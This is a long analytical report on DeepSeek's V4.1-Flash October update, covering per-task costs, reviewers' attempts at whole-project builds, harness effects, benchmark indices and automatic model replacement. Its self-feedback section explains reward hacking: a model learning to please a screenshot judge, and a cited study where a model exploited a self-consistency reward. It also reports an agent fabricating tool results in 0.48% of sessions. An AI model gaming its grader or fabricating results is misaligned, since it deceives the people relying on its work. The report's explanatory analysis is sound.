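Vals AI found that the September version cost $0.303 per test on its own index, at high effort. This also suggests that a substantial piece of professional work costs around 30 cents, but the tasks are different, so the figure can't show whether the update lowered costs.

### Cheap tokens and cheap tasks

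The October version costs less per token than is typical for open-weight models of similar size. Artificial Analysis gives medians of $0.43 per million input tokens and $1.68 per million output tokens for this group, well above DeepSeek's peak rates. But the model writes so much that it doesn't cost less than is typical per task, and it ranks only 21st of 43 models on cost. It ranks second of 121 on score.

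A comparison with Grok 4.5 shows the same effect. Artificial Analysis publishes a blended price for each model, assuming 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. By that measure, Grok 4.5 is 6.6 times as expensive as V4.1-Flash ($1.21 per million tokens compared with $0.18). On index version 4.3, where Grok 4.5 and the September version of V4.1-Flash had almost equal scores of 39 and 40, Grok 4.5 cost only 3.9 times as much per task ($1.04 compared with $0.27) because it wrote less than a third as many tokens.

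DeepSeek's unusually large cache discount also helps it in such comparisons. Artificial Analysis (2026) called the discount a key reason for V4-Flash-0731's low cost per task, and said most of the industry offers 90%. The discount applies on DeepSeek's own API. Other companies can host the model because its weights are open, but a host with the same basic prices and a 90% discount would charge 40% more for the agent job above. Users who rarely send the same text twice gain little from the discount on any API.

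Prices can also change while the models stay the same. In July, the day before DeepSeek released V4-Flash-0731, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. A cut like that can move a competitor past DeepSeek on a cost chart, so any claim that a model is on the Pareto curve should include a date.

Artificial Analysis plots score against cost per task, with a Pareto line through the best combinations. V4-Flash-0731 was on that line in July, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, describes it as alone at the far left of the chart, with a score of 50 at roughly $0.028 per task.

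The October version's $0.26 is about nine times that, but Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index, so neither the two costs nor the scores of 50 and 45 are directly comparable. Part of the increase is real, though. The agent job in the example would have cost about $0.036 at July's V4-Flash prices, compared with $0.113 at peak rates now. The October update may have made V4.1-Flash slightly cheaper to use, but a customer who started with V4-Flash in July probably pays more today for the same amount of text.

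### The cost of a solved task

Cost per task usually means cost per attempt, including attempts that fail. A buyer may care more about the cost of each success:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt / success rate

A higher score lowers the cost per solved task even if the cost per attempt stays the same. On DeepSWE, the rise from 74.2% to 77.0% alone would lower it by 3.6%. If the cost per attempt also fell by 16%, as in the agent example, the cost per solved task would fall by 19%.

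Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models, uses this measure to compare V4-Flash with GPT-5.6 Luna on DeepSWE. With one attempt per task, at $0.61 each, Luna solved 67.2% of tasks, or 110 per $100. V4-Flash solved fewer per attempt, but because it cost less, it solved 532 per $100. With two attempts per task, at a total of about $0.20, V4-Flash succeeded at least once on 70.1% of tasks.

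That comparison leaves out the cost of finding the successful attempt. DeepSWE has a program that checks each solution, so identifying the right one is free. In ordinary work, a person may have to read two long code changes and decide which, if either, is correct. Ten minutes of a programmer's time costs far more than $0.20, so for work that people must check, the October version's higher score is probably worth more than any saving on tokens.

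### Averages can hide losses

DeepSeek's chart and Artificial Analysis' index both report averages, so they can't show that the update is better for every kind of task. The average cost can also fall while hard tasks become more expensive, if easy tasks become much cheaper.

DeepSeek says the improvement holds in several harnesses, but its chart covers only one, mini-swe-v2. This matters because an agent's token use, and therefore its cost, varies with the harness. However, DeepSeek doesn't list mini-swe-v2 among the products it optimised the update for, so the result is less likely to depend on special tuning.

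Testers who run both sets of weights could settle much of this by publishing the cost and outcome of every attempt. They should also show how much the results vary between runs. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, which covers another software engineering test, does this by plotting accuracy against cost, with bars for the lowest and highest results across runs.

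## Can it build a whole project from a short request, and how much does the harness matter?

The October version can turn a short request into a good-looking program that runs, usually for well under a dollar, but independent testers found serious faults in several of the programs. The harness also makes a large difference. With the September version, changing only the harness moved the DeepSWE score by almost nine points, about three times the gain DeepSeek reports on that test for the October update.

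### Wish-driven programming

DeepSeek titled its October announcement "Wish-Driven Programming Made Real" but didn't define the term. 字母榜's *许愿式编程发布，谁说梁文锋不宠“小白”？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, takes it to mean that the user states an idea and the model plans the work, writes the code, checks the result and hands over something that runs. Ordinary coding agents take the same steps but often stop to ask for permission or a decision. Beginners, unlike programmers, often can't answer those questions, so the model has to settle them itself.

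A short request like "Make a racing game" doesn't specify how the car handles, what happens when it hits a wall or how the track looks, so the model has to make sensible choices as well as write working code.

DeepSeek published short animations of four projects:

- a 3D model of the Forbidden City, the imperial palace complex in Beijing
- a racing game that runs in a web browser
- a recreation of the puzzle game Portal 2, built with the Godot game engine
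- "Valley of Ages", a 3D scene that moves from prehistoric times to the modern era

In the Chinese announcement, DeepSeek says the model built them in DeepSeek Harness with few prompts, little reference material and very few rounds of interaction. DeepSeek doesn't give the prompts or say how many attempts it made.

The demonstrations show that the model can sometimes produce work like this, but not how often. If a project turned out well only one time in ten, a company that made 20 attempts would still have an 88% chance of getting at least one good result to publish. A short animation also leaves much of the work unseen, because the viewer can't drive the car or walk behind the palace.

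### What independent testers got

The day after the release, 四木相对论 tried to reproduce two of the demonstrations, running each model in its developer's harness at the default effort setting.

The October version took 37 minutes on the Forbidden City. The reviewer liked the design and colours, but the model had built one palace instead of a complex. A gate disappeared when viewed from behind, and hollow buildings stood on the city wall. Another round of instructions improved the lighting but did not fix the 3D faults. Claude Opus 5.5 took 23 minutes and produced the most reliable version. GPT-6.1 Sol took seven minutes and built a whole complex, though its main hall floated in the air.

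The racing game took 42 minutes and looked closer to DeepSeek's demonstration than the versions from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did, but its steering was reversed, so the car kept crashing. The reviewer saw other developers report the same fault. The two OpenAI models' games looked crude but worked, and Luna finished its game in under a minute and a half.

四木相对论 concluded that neither attempt had reproduced the official result. The reviewer also read the run records and found that the October version spent much of its time calling tools, checking and revising, but was only fair at recovering from errors. Its checks evidently didn't include testing whether the car turned the correct way when steered left.

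A more favourable review, 猿大侠's *崩了5个小时后，DeepSeek发布最新模型，实测完，真的杀穿了* (2026), compared the October version with GPT-6 Sol on six projects. One yuan is about 15 US cents.

| Project | October version | GPT-6 Sol | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video explaining a flying Tesla | 48 min, 2.9 yuan | 7 min, 7.8 yuan | GPT-6 Sol easier to follow |
| Video introducing the October version | 28 min, 1.9 yuan | 3 min, 5.6 yuan | October version better |
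| Flying Tesla in Blender, a 3D modelling program | 1 hour, 1.97 yuan | 27 min, 21 yuan | October version failed |
| 3D web page of Beijing's Temple of Heaven | 1 hour, 2.54 yuan | 9 min, 6.9 yuan | October version better |
| Copy of Plants vs. Zombies | 19 min, 1 yuan | 5 min, 0.5 yuan | October version looked better |
| Copy of Minecraft | 38 min, 2.2 yuan | 12 min, 4.2 yuan | October version better |

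In total, the October version took about four times as long and cost a little over a quarter as much. Its one clear failure was an attempt to reproduce a scene from a video, in which its car flew around aimlessly. The reviewer blamed the model's poor understanding of images and video, and advised against giving it such work for now.

Zhang (2026), in *我向新版 DeepSeek 许了个愿，4 块钱让特斯拉飞起来*, had more success with the same flying car. Given the video and several prompts, the model built a 3D web page that had almost no bugs and captured the main stages of the stunt. Zhang then tried again in DeepSeek Harness with text alone. That page took 35 minutes and cost about four yuan, and Zhang found almost nothing to criticise. But the text was a prompt that someone else had already published for this scene, not a casual request. Zhang adds that getting a finished result in one go usually takes specific prompts.

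Zhang's other projects had mixed results. A 3D Paris had houses, pedestrians and the Seine, but its Eiffel Tower didn't look much like the real one. The model also made a complete copy of a hand-drawn shooting game that Zhang found on GitHub. Copying a game is easier than designing one, because most of the design choices have already been made.

Zhang estimates that building the flying car page with GPT-6.1 Sol or a Claude model would have cost at least 100 yuan. That seems too high as a general guide, since the most expensive GPT-6 Sol project in 猿大侠's comparison cost 21 yuan.

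Reviewers generally ran each project once and judged it by eye, so these trials can't establish a success rate. But the reviewers agree that the October version is slow and cheap, and that its work looks good but tends to show faults when someone uses the program. BuildingBench, which ranks 3D reconstructions of buildings, offers a somewhat more systematic sign of progress. Zhang reports that the model rose from thirteenth place there in September to the top five.

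### How DeepSeek builds coding tasks

Training a coding agent with reinforcement learning requires many tasks and a reliable way to grade them. DeepSeek explains in its September technical report how it uses agents to create both. It credits essentially all the gains from post-training to better data and training environments, not new algorithms.

Each task has three parts: a problem, an environment to work in and a system for checking the result. DeepSeek takes its raw material from public GitHub projects with enough stars (users' bookmarks) and from coding sessions by its employees and outside partners. It keeps the sessions that were very complex or that the model handled badly. Several agents then divide the work:

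1. One agent checks that the project runs in a container, a sealed-off software environment, and that a program can mark the work. It picks a starting point in the project's history or in a recorded session, designs several substantial additions or changes, and lists what the tests should check.
2. Another agent installs the necessary software, writes the tests and the task description, tries everything out and removes traces that could reveal the solution.
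3. Several agents attempt the task.
4. An inspector reviews the environment and the attempts. It looks for factual errors, tests that don't match the description and ways to pass without doing the work.
5. If the task fails inspection, a repair agent fixes it, adjusts checks that are too easy or too hard, and sends it back for verification.

For example, the description might ask for an "export" button while the tests check for one labelled "download". A good solution would fail the tests, and training would discourage it. The attempts in step 3 help expose such mistakes before the task is used for training.

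Difficulty matters because group-based RL learns from differences between attempts at the same task. Suppose the model succeeds with probability p on each of n attempts. Leaving aside the length penalty, the attempts are informative only if at least one succeeds and at least one fails. The chance of that is:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% for a task the model solves half the time, but only 34% for one it solves 95% of the time and 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. Most of the computing time spent on very easy and very hard tasks is therefore wasted.

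DeepSeek also trains the model to construct better tasks by rewarding it for their difficulty and correctness. So even in September, the model was helping to produce its own training material.

This method suits work with a definite test, such as repairing a calendar or adding a feature. It is harder to apply to a request like "make a 3D Forbidden City", because a program can check that the page loads but can't easily check whether the result looks like a palace.

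### Learning from its own judgement

Self-feedback could fill that gap. DeepSeek says it used RL with self-feedback to make the October version better at building whole projects, from games to 3D modelling. The announcement gives no further details, and the September report doesn't describe the technique.

In such training, the model could write a racing game, open it in a browser and take a screenshot. If the screenshot showed that the car had sunk into the road, the model would correct the code. After several rounds of checking and correcting, it would submit the game. A judge, which might be the same model with different instructions, would then score the game against a list of requirements. Training would reinforce what the model did in the attempts that scored above average.

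According to DeepSeek, the September version already used screenshots to inspect and correct its own work on web pages and office tasks. Using the final score as a reward goes further, because the model's judgement then changes its weights. 字母榜 points out that this allows much larger training runs, because a model can judge far more attempts than people could.

The known weakness is that the model may learn to please the judge instead of doing the job well. Take two invented attempts at the racing game, one beautiful with reversed steering and one plain that works:

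| Judge | Beautiful but broken | Plain but working | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at screenshots | 9 | 5 | The broken game |
| Also presses the left key and checks the car's position | 2 | 5 | The working game |

If the same model writes the game and judges it, it will probably miss some of the same problems both times. For example, a model that doesn't test the steering while building the game may not test it while judging, either.

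In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for giving the most common answer among its own attempts. Its reasoning improved at first, but after prolonged training it learned to exploit the reward and its performance collapsed. A model can earn the full reward under this rule by giving the same wrong answer every time. Judging a game from screenshots is a different task, but the risk is similar whenever the reward depends on the model's own opinion.

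A still image from a favourable angle would not show the reversed steering or the disappearing gate. One would expect such faults from a model that learned largely from screenshots, but they are weak evidence about DeepSeek's training method, because opposing models also made 3D mistakes and the September version may have had the same faults.

A developer can reduce the problem by running the program wherever possible, using the judge only for things like appearance, and having people check a sample of the scores. DeepSeek doesn't say which of these safeguards it used in October.

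### One model in eight harness set-ups

In September, DeepSeek ran the same weights on the same tasks in eight set-ups from six harness families, all at effort 100. Only the harness changed, including its instructions, tools and way of managing the conversation.

| Harness | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% |
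| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

Scores vary between harnesses by 8.7 points on DeepSWE and 6.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Choosing a better harness can help about as much as raising the effort from 25 to 100, which added 8.2 points on each test.

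Chance is unlikely to explain the whole range of scores. With eight runs of each DeepSWE task, the difference between two harnesses should have a standard error of at most about 2.2 points from run-to-run variation. The gap between mini-SWE and OpenCode is about four times that. The gaps among Pi, Codex and OpenCode are too small to distinguish from chance. Four versions of Claude Code scored between 68.4% and 69.8% on DeepSWE, so updating a harness may matter much less than switching to another.

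The two best set-ups on both tests, mini-SWE and Minimal mode, are also among the simplest, since they give the model only a command line. Standard mode offers 26 tools, including web search, and PTC mode lets the model write short programs that call 24 tools. A longer list gives the model more to read and more chances to pick the wrong tool. But both benchmarks consist of work that suits a command line, and Terminal-Bench ran without network access, so web search was useless there. An agent that has to research a topic or inspect a web page may well do better with more tools.

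DeepSeek concludes that the model's abilities transfer well between harnesses. That is fair in one sense, because even the lowest DeepSWE score is 11 points above the 54.4% DeepSeek reported for V4-Flash. But the choice of harness still matters to a buyer. On 1,000 tasks like these, the model would fail about 258 in mini-SWE and 345 in OpenCode, a third more. DeepSeek's headline scores for the September version, 74.2% and 90.6%, are also the highest in each column, while the averages across the eight set-ups are 69.0% and 87.0%.

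The harness also affects the cost, mainly through caching. Zhang's flying car page used 37.5 million tokens, of which the model wrote 330,000, and 99.6% of the input came from the cache. At DeepSeek's peak rates, the job would have cost about $0.66, or about $1.17 if only 95% of the input had come from the cache.

### What "optimised for" can mean

In September, DeepSeek both trained its model to work in its harness and adapted the harness to the model. *DeepSeek Harness 更新* (杨, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash specifically for the Standard, PTC and Minimal modes. The harness release of the same day also made it possible to change the system prompt without discarding the existing cache.

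Training in a harness doesn't guarantee a high score with it. DeepSeek's September report describes RL runs that included OpenCode and Pi, yet these were two of the three lowest-scoring harnesses on DeepSWE. PTC mode trailed Claude Code on both tests despite its special training. The training may still have helped, but DeepSeek doesn't show scores without it.

For the October version, DeepSeek names DeepSeek Harness, CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy but doesn't give separate scores for them. CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, both Tencent products, weren't in the September comparison either, so there is no baseline for measuring their improvement. A customer can reasonably try the named products first, but being named isn't evidence that they work best.

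To measure the effect of this tuning, a tester would need to run both versions in a harness DeepSeek tuned the model for and in another one. Suppose the score rose from 70% to 76% in DeepSeek Harness and from 66% to 69% in OpenCode. The update would have helped in both, but by three points more in DeepSeek Harness. A company that already uses OpenCode could expect the smaller gain unless it switched.

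DeepSeek plans to develop its models and harness more closely together. That could improve the combination but make its scores a poorer guide for people who use the model in a different harness. Buyers choosing between models will learn most by running their own tasks several times in the harness they intend to use.

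## How does it compare with other models in independent tests?

In mid-October, the October version scored 45 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, second among 121 open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters. It was slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol and about eight points below GPT-6 Astra, one of the leaders. Ten days after the release, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index with different tests. The October version scored 32 on the new index, which was 25 points below GPT-6 Astra.

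### What the index contains

Artificial Analysis used version 4.3.2 of its index for the score of 45. It is a weighted average of ten tests, with weights that Artificial Analysis set in September for version 4.3:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects that run over several weeks | 15% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts, and admit when it doesn't know | 15% | Yes |
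| GDPval-AA | Professional tasks that end in a finished file | 10% | No |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 10% | No |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 10% | No |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 10% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across several apps | 5% | Yes |
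| AA-LCR | Reason about long texts | 5% | No |

A gain of ten points on AA-Briefcase adds 1.5 points to the index, while the same gain on AA-LCR adds only half a point.

On GDP.pdf, a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets all the criteria that experts wrote for that task. The test has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria in total. In early September the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 33.2%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

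AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA work differently, because there is no single correct version of a business report. Language models acting as judges compare two submissions and pick the better one, and the results give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. (AA-Briefcase also checks each submission against a list of requirements.) Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a score with this formula:

test score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

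In version 4.3.2, the GDPval-AA scale fixes the September version of V4.1-Flash at a rating of 1600, which corresponds to a score of 55%. A model rated 100 points higher scores 60%, which adds half a point to its index score.

The judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If they favour work that resembles their own, DeepSeek is at a slight disadvantage. Artificial Analysis spreads the comparisons across three judges to reduce this bias, but that mostly limits the effect of one judge favouring its own model family. It doesn't help DeepSeek, which has no model on the panel.

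### The October score

A score of 45 is very high for an open-weight model, as the median for the 121 comparable models is 19. On version 4.3, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with 53. Opus 5 scored 51, GPT-5.6 Sol 47, Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3-Flash 42 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 36. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) reported a score of 40 for the September version of V4.1-Flash. That is one point higher than its score on version 4.3.2.

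Franzen wrote in September that early outside evidence pointed to good value for money but not a clear lead in capability. Osawa reported that the October update brought the model closer to the frontier. These scores are consistent with both accounts, since the gap to GPT-6 Astra shrank from about 13 points to about 8.

In DeepSeek's own table, the October version beats GPT-5.6 Sol on eight of ten tests, whereas the index has GPT-5.6 Sol slightly ahead. The difference most likely comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's table mostly covers coding, agent work and images, while the index also covers factual recall, physics and long documents.

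The index does provide good evidence that the improvement isn't limited to the tests DeepSeek chose to publish. Three of the ten tests also appear, in some form, in DeepSeek's table. If Artificial Analysis had found exactly the gains DeepSeek reports on them, they would have raised the index by:

- 11.1 × 10% = 1.1 points for Terminal-Bench 4.0
- 5.8 × 10% = 0.6 points for Humanity's Last Exam
- 5.7 × 5% = 0.3 points for AutomationBench

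The three shared tests account for 2 points of the index's 6-point rise. The other 4 would have to come from the remaining seven tests, which must have improved by about five points on average. The three shared tests would have had to improve by an average of 24 points to explain the whole rise, which seems very unlikely.

### Tests that DeepSeek also ran

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each three times. DeepSeek's reported gain of 11.1 points equals about seven tasks. A simple calculation that treats the two scores as independent puts the gain at only 1.3 standard errors, so this test alone can't establish that the model improved.

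The two companies also use different harnesses, with DeepSeek running the October version in Claude Code and Artificial Analysis running every model in mini-swe-agent. Scores for the rival models suggest that the two methods give similar results. Artificial Analysis measured 49.0% for Opus 5, compared with 51.8% in DeepSeek's table, a difference of about two tasks. Both report 39.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an exact match that may mean DeepSeek copied the figure. A gap of a few points between the two companies' scores for the October version would therefore not be unusual.

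AutomationBench results are harder to compare because DeepSeek used the public tasks, while Artificial Analysis uses 657 tasks that Zapier, the test's creator, keeps private. Artificial Analysis also gives partial credit. Suppose an agent has to update a customer's record, send an invoice, notify a colleague and close a ticket. If it does three of the four, it scores 75%. But if it also breaks a rule, for example by emailing the invoice to the wrong customer, it scores zero.

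These choices change the scores a lot. Opus 5 scores 50.3 in DeepSeek's table, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule on only 28.3% of the private tasks. A score on one version of the test is therefore a poor guide to the score on the other.

DeepSeek and Artificial Analysis both run Humanity's Last Exam without tools. In version 4.3.2, Artificial Analysis kept the original exam's prompts and had another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, check each answer against the official one. In late October it replaced the exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. DeepSeek's score of 42.6 comes from the original exam, so it can't be compared with HLE-Diamond scores.

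Independent testing is most limited for images. The AI researcher Raschka (2026) notes in *aa intelligence index* that the index consists mainly of English text and doesn't fully assess a model's work with images or other languages. It therefore provides little evidence about the gains DeepSeek reports on BabyVision, ZeroBench and Chartography.

### A new index and a wider gap

On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index. It dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR, made several other tests harder or cleaner, and added two tests that together make up 30% of the score.

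FrontierCode 2.0, from the AI company Cognition, has 132 private tasks in real open-source projects. Like ordinary coding tests, it checks whether a change works, but it also assesses whether the project's maintainers would accept it. An agent can therefore fail with working code, for example by rewriting far more of the program than the task required. Failing any essential check means a score of zero.

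Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 public tasks in which an agent carries out scientific research from the command line. Every check has to pass.

| Model, at max effort unless noted | Index v5 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 46% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 42% | 63% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (effort not stated) | 46 | 25.5% | 34% |
| V4.1-Flash, October version | 32 | 28% | 13% |

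The October version had the best FrontierCode score of any open-weight model. It also beat two closed models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7% and GPT-6 Luna at 25.2%, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026). With 132 tasks, a score of 28% has a standard error of about four points, so these small leads could be luck, but the 18-point gap to Opus 5.5 is too large to be.

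On Terminal-Bench-Science, the October version solved the equivalent of nine tasks out of 70, or about 13%. That was the best result at the time for any model with available weights, but Claude Haiku 5.5, a small closed model, scored 20%. This test accounts for about 7 of the 26 points that separate the October version from Opus 5.5 on the index.

New tests can shift a model's score a lot. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 in July and 38 in September, both at max effort. Not every model scored lower on version 5 of the tests, though. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 on version 4.3 to 57 on version 5, while the October version of V4.1-Flash fell from 45 to 32.

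A likely explanation is that the new index gives more weight to things the model is bad at, above all scientific research. It seems less likely that open-weight models had learned too much from public tests. Private tasks and answers did rise from 45% to 60% of the index, which 杨 presents as a way to limit the effect of test questions leaking into training data. But according to Artificial Analysis, the gap between open and closed models is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public. DeepSeek's model also does comparatively well on FrontierCode, which is private and came out after the model.

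The comparison also depends on the effort setting. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its low setting, slightly more than the October version scored at max. Comparing the models only at max effort therefore doesn't show how low a closed model's effort can be set before DeepSeek's model matches its score.

The slightly higher November score of 33 comes from version 5.0.1, for which Artificial Analysis regraded the physics test.

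### What users prefer

On the website Arena, people ask for a web page or app, see what two unnamed models have built and choose the one they prefer. Arena uses these choices to rank models for web development. On October 19, the October version had 1,670 points at max effort and was the highest-ranked open-weight model, according to 智东西's *夯爆！DeepSeek又拿下全球第一* (2026).

It was 12 points behind GPT-6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that the higher-rated model wins is:

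1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

With a 12-point difference, people would choose the higher-rated model 52% of the time and DeepSeek's model 48% of the time. DeepSeek's model also ranked above Opus 5, though Opus 5 was tested at high effort, not max.

The model does much better here than on version 5 of the index, but the two results are compatible. Appearance counts for a lot in a web page, and voters may not use the page long enough to find its faults. Reviewers who tried the October version on whole projects mostly liked how its work looked and found the problems later. Arena's ranking is probably more useful to someone who needs a landing page than to someone who needs an analysis of laboratory data.

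智东西 also reports that the model is on the Pareto frontier of Arena's chart of score against price. It says the model's average cost per DeepSWE task fell by about 60% from the September version, a far larger drop than on Artificial Analysis' index.

Arena's agent ranking is based on real sessions. DoNews' *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜首* (2026) gives the October version's results from 7,498 sessions at max effort. It placed first among open-weight models and 11th overall. It also led the open-weight models in confirmed task success, users' praise and complaints, reliability in running commands, and responsiveness to steering. It made up tool calls or results 0.48% of the time, the seventh-best rate overall. A language model wrote the DoNews item automatically, so the finer details are less certain than the ranking, which agrees with 智东西's report on web development.

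Real sessions have an advantage over benchmarks because they consist of tasks people wanted done. But their results are harder to interpret, since users may give easier tasks to a cheap model than to an expensive one.

### Where the model stands in December 2026

The competing models in DeepSeek's table were already out of date in October. Since then, Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra.

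The October version has also lost its place near the top of the open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on version 5, 14 points more than the October version, and 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest score of any model Artificial Analysis had tested. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights weren't yet public in October, but Moonshot had promised them by November 4. Among models whose weights were public then, the October version tied for first with Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

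In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December), Raschka used scores from Artificial Analysis' index to calculate that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 is presumably further behind, because it scores much lower on the same index.

An older evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, although it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of them, including one that CAISI built, used tasks that developers couldn't have trained on. This estimate and the three-month estimate cover different models and use different methods, so they don't show that the gap has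 narrowed.

DeepSeek's next large model, the promised V4.1-Pro, could change the ranking, but it hadn't appeared by mid-November. In its September announcement, DeepSeek (2026) said the new architecture was designed to scale to larger models.

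## What changes for people who use or host the model?

People who use DeepSeek's API got the October version automatically. Developers name a model in each request, and on October 17 requests for "deepseek-flash" began going to the October version instead of the September one. People who run the model on their own machines keep the version they downloaded until they replace it.

### One name for a series of models

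API customers don't seem to have a way to stay on the September version. In its change log, DeepSeek tells them to use deepseek-flash for the latest model and lists no separate name for the older one. DeepSeek does sometimes put dates in the names of models it offers for short trials. The beta test of V4.1-Flash in early September ran under the name deepseek-v4.1-flash-expires-on-0910, and TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek would take it offline on September 10.

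DeepSeek has been updating models under unchanged names for years. It upgraded the model behind the name deepseek-chat ten times between May 2024 and December 2025, including two upgrades a week apart. In April 2026 it switched to names that include the generation, such as deepseek-v4-flash, but it continued to update the models behind them.

DeepSeek retired V4-Flash in September and "temporarily" sends requests for it to V4.1-Flash. An app built on V4-Flash in August and left unchanged has therefore presumably switched models twice. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) advises developers to switch to the new name anyway, so that their logs show which model answered.

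### The plan to replace V4-Pro

DeepSeek also planned to redirect V4-Pro users' requests to V4.1-Flash, but cancelled the plan. It announced the change on September 9, promising to charge the lower Flash price, and postponed it the next day, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026). DeepSeek told customers in an email that the new model had "comprehensively surpassed V4 Pro across all key metrics", according to a copy lionkor posted in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)* (2026). 第一财经's *DeepSeek：9月14日后将继续提供V4 Pro的API调用服务* (2026) reported that DeepSeek dropped the plan on September 11.

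The switch would have saved these customers a lot of money, since at peak times V4-Pro's output costs 27 yuan per million tokens and V4.1-Flash's costs 8. Some evidently preferred to keep paying for the model they knew.

That made sense for some of them, because V4.1-Flash wasn't better at everything. Yotta Labs points out that V4-Pro led on tests of knowledge and reasoning without tools. V4-Pro scored 42.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, about six points more than the September version of V4.1-Flash. The October version has almost closed that gap, so a customer who tested V4.1-Flash in September and rejected it for this reason might now decide differently.

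### Arguments for and against automatic replacement

Automatic replacement gives every customer the improvements at once, including those who would never upgrade on their own. It also saves the provider money, because each version needs its own machines and its own copy of the weights, however few people use it.

Splitting traffic between two versions also adds cost, as one developer argued in the Hacker News discussion under nickweb's *DeepSeek launching v4.1 flash cheaper and more capable than v4 pro* (2026). If a service handles 100 requests at a time on average, and the number varies randomly by about 10 (the square root of 100), it needs room for 120 to leave a margin of twice that variation. If customers split evenly between two versions, each handles an average of 50 requests, the number varies by about 7, and each version needs room for 64, or 128 in total. A version that averages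 only four requests at a time needs room for eight, twice its average load. The developer would expect Anthropic to bear this cost, given its prices, but not DeepSeek.

The main argument against automatic replacement is that a model that is better on average can still break a working product. In the same discussion, Willison said that API providers should lean towards not swapping models on paying customers, however much better the new one is meant to be. A developer at an education department gave the example of its student chatbot, which is instructed not to discuss sex, drugs or mental health. About every other model upgrade measurably changed how well the chatbot followed those instructions, so the department puts each new model through a lengthy safety review. If the provider replaces the model overnight, students use the new one before the review has started.

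A change in the model can cause problems even for a product built to handle odd answers. If the model returns badly formatted data 1% of the time, the product can ask again, but if the rate jumps to 20%, the retries may cost too much or take too long. Some developers replied that language models are unpredictable anyway, so a careful customer should already be prepared for odd answers. That is good advice, but another developer said that a six-sided die and an eight-sided die are both random, and players would still object if someone swapped them in the middle of a game.

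DeepSeek could address most of the objections by keeping the old version available under a dated name for a few weeks. This would temporarily use some of its capacity.

### Testing a new version

A regression test checks whether an update has made anything worse. For a language model, it can be fairly simple:

1. Collect requests from real use, including some that have caused trouble before.
2. Decide what counts as a correct answer and how much deterioration is acceptable.
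3. Run every request on both versions with the same instructions, tools and effort.
4. Compare correctness, format, length and cost.

This invented example uses 200 requests, each with 2,000 tokens of new input, at DeepSeek's off-peak prices:

| Measure | September version | October version | Acceptable limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 172 | 180 | At least 170 | Pass |
| Valid format | 199 | 193 | At least 198 | Fail |
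| Average output | 3,100 tokens | 2,600 tokens | At most 3,400 | Pass |
| Cost per 1,000 requests | $2.16 | $1.86 | At most $2.40 | Pass |

The new version is cheaper and more often correct, but a product with 10,000 requests a day would go from about 50 badly formatted answers a day to 350. The developer could fix this with structured output, which blocks any token that would break the required format but doesn't check that the content is right.

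Rare faults take many requests to find. If the new version fails in a new way on 1% of requests, a test of 100 requests has a 63% chance of revealing it, and a test of 300 has a 95% chance.

Shorter answers could be worse in products such as tutoring apps, so length needs its own check there. It helps to count reasoning tokens separately from answer tokens.

Customers who saved their September results can use them for comparison. Others can run the September weights on their own or rented machines, provided they set the effort as a number, because the named levels differ between DeepSeek's API and self-hosting software. The vLLM project also recommends including at least one image when testing a new installation, because text requests don't use the separate component that handles images.

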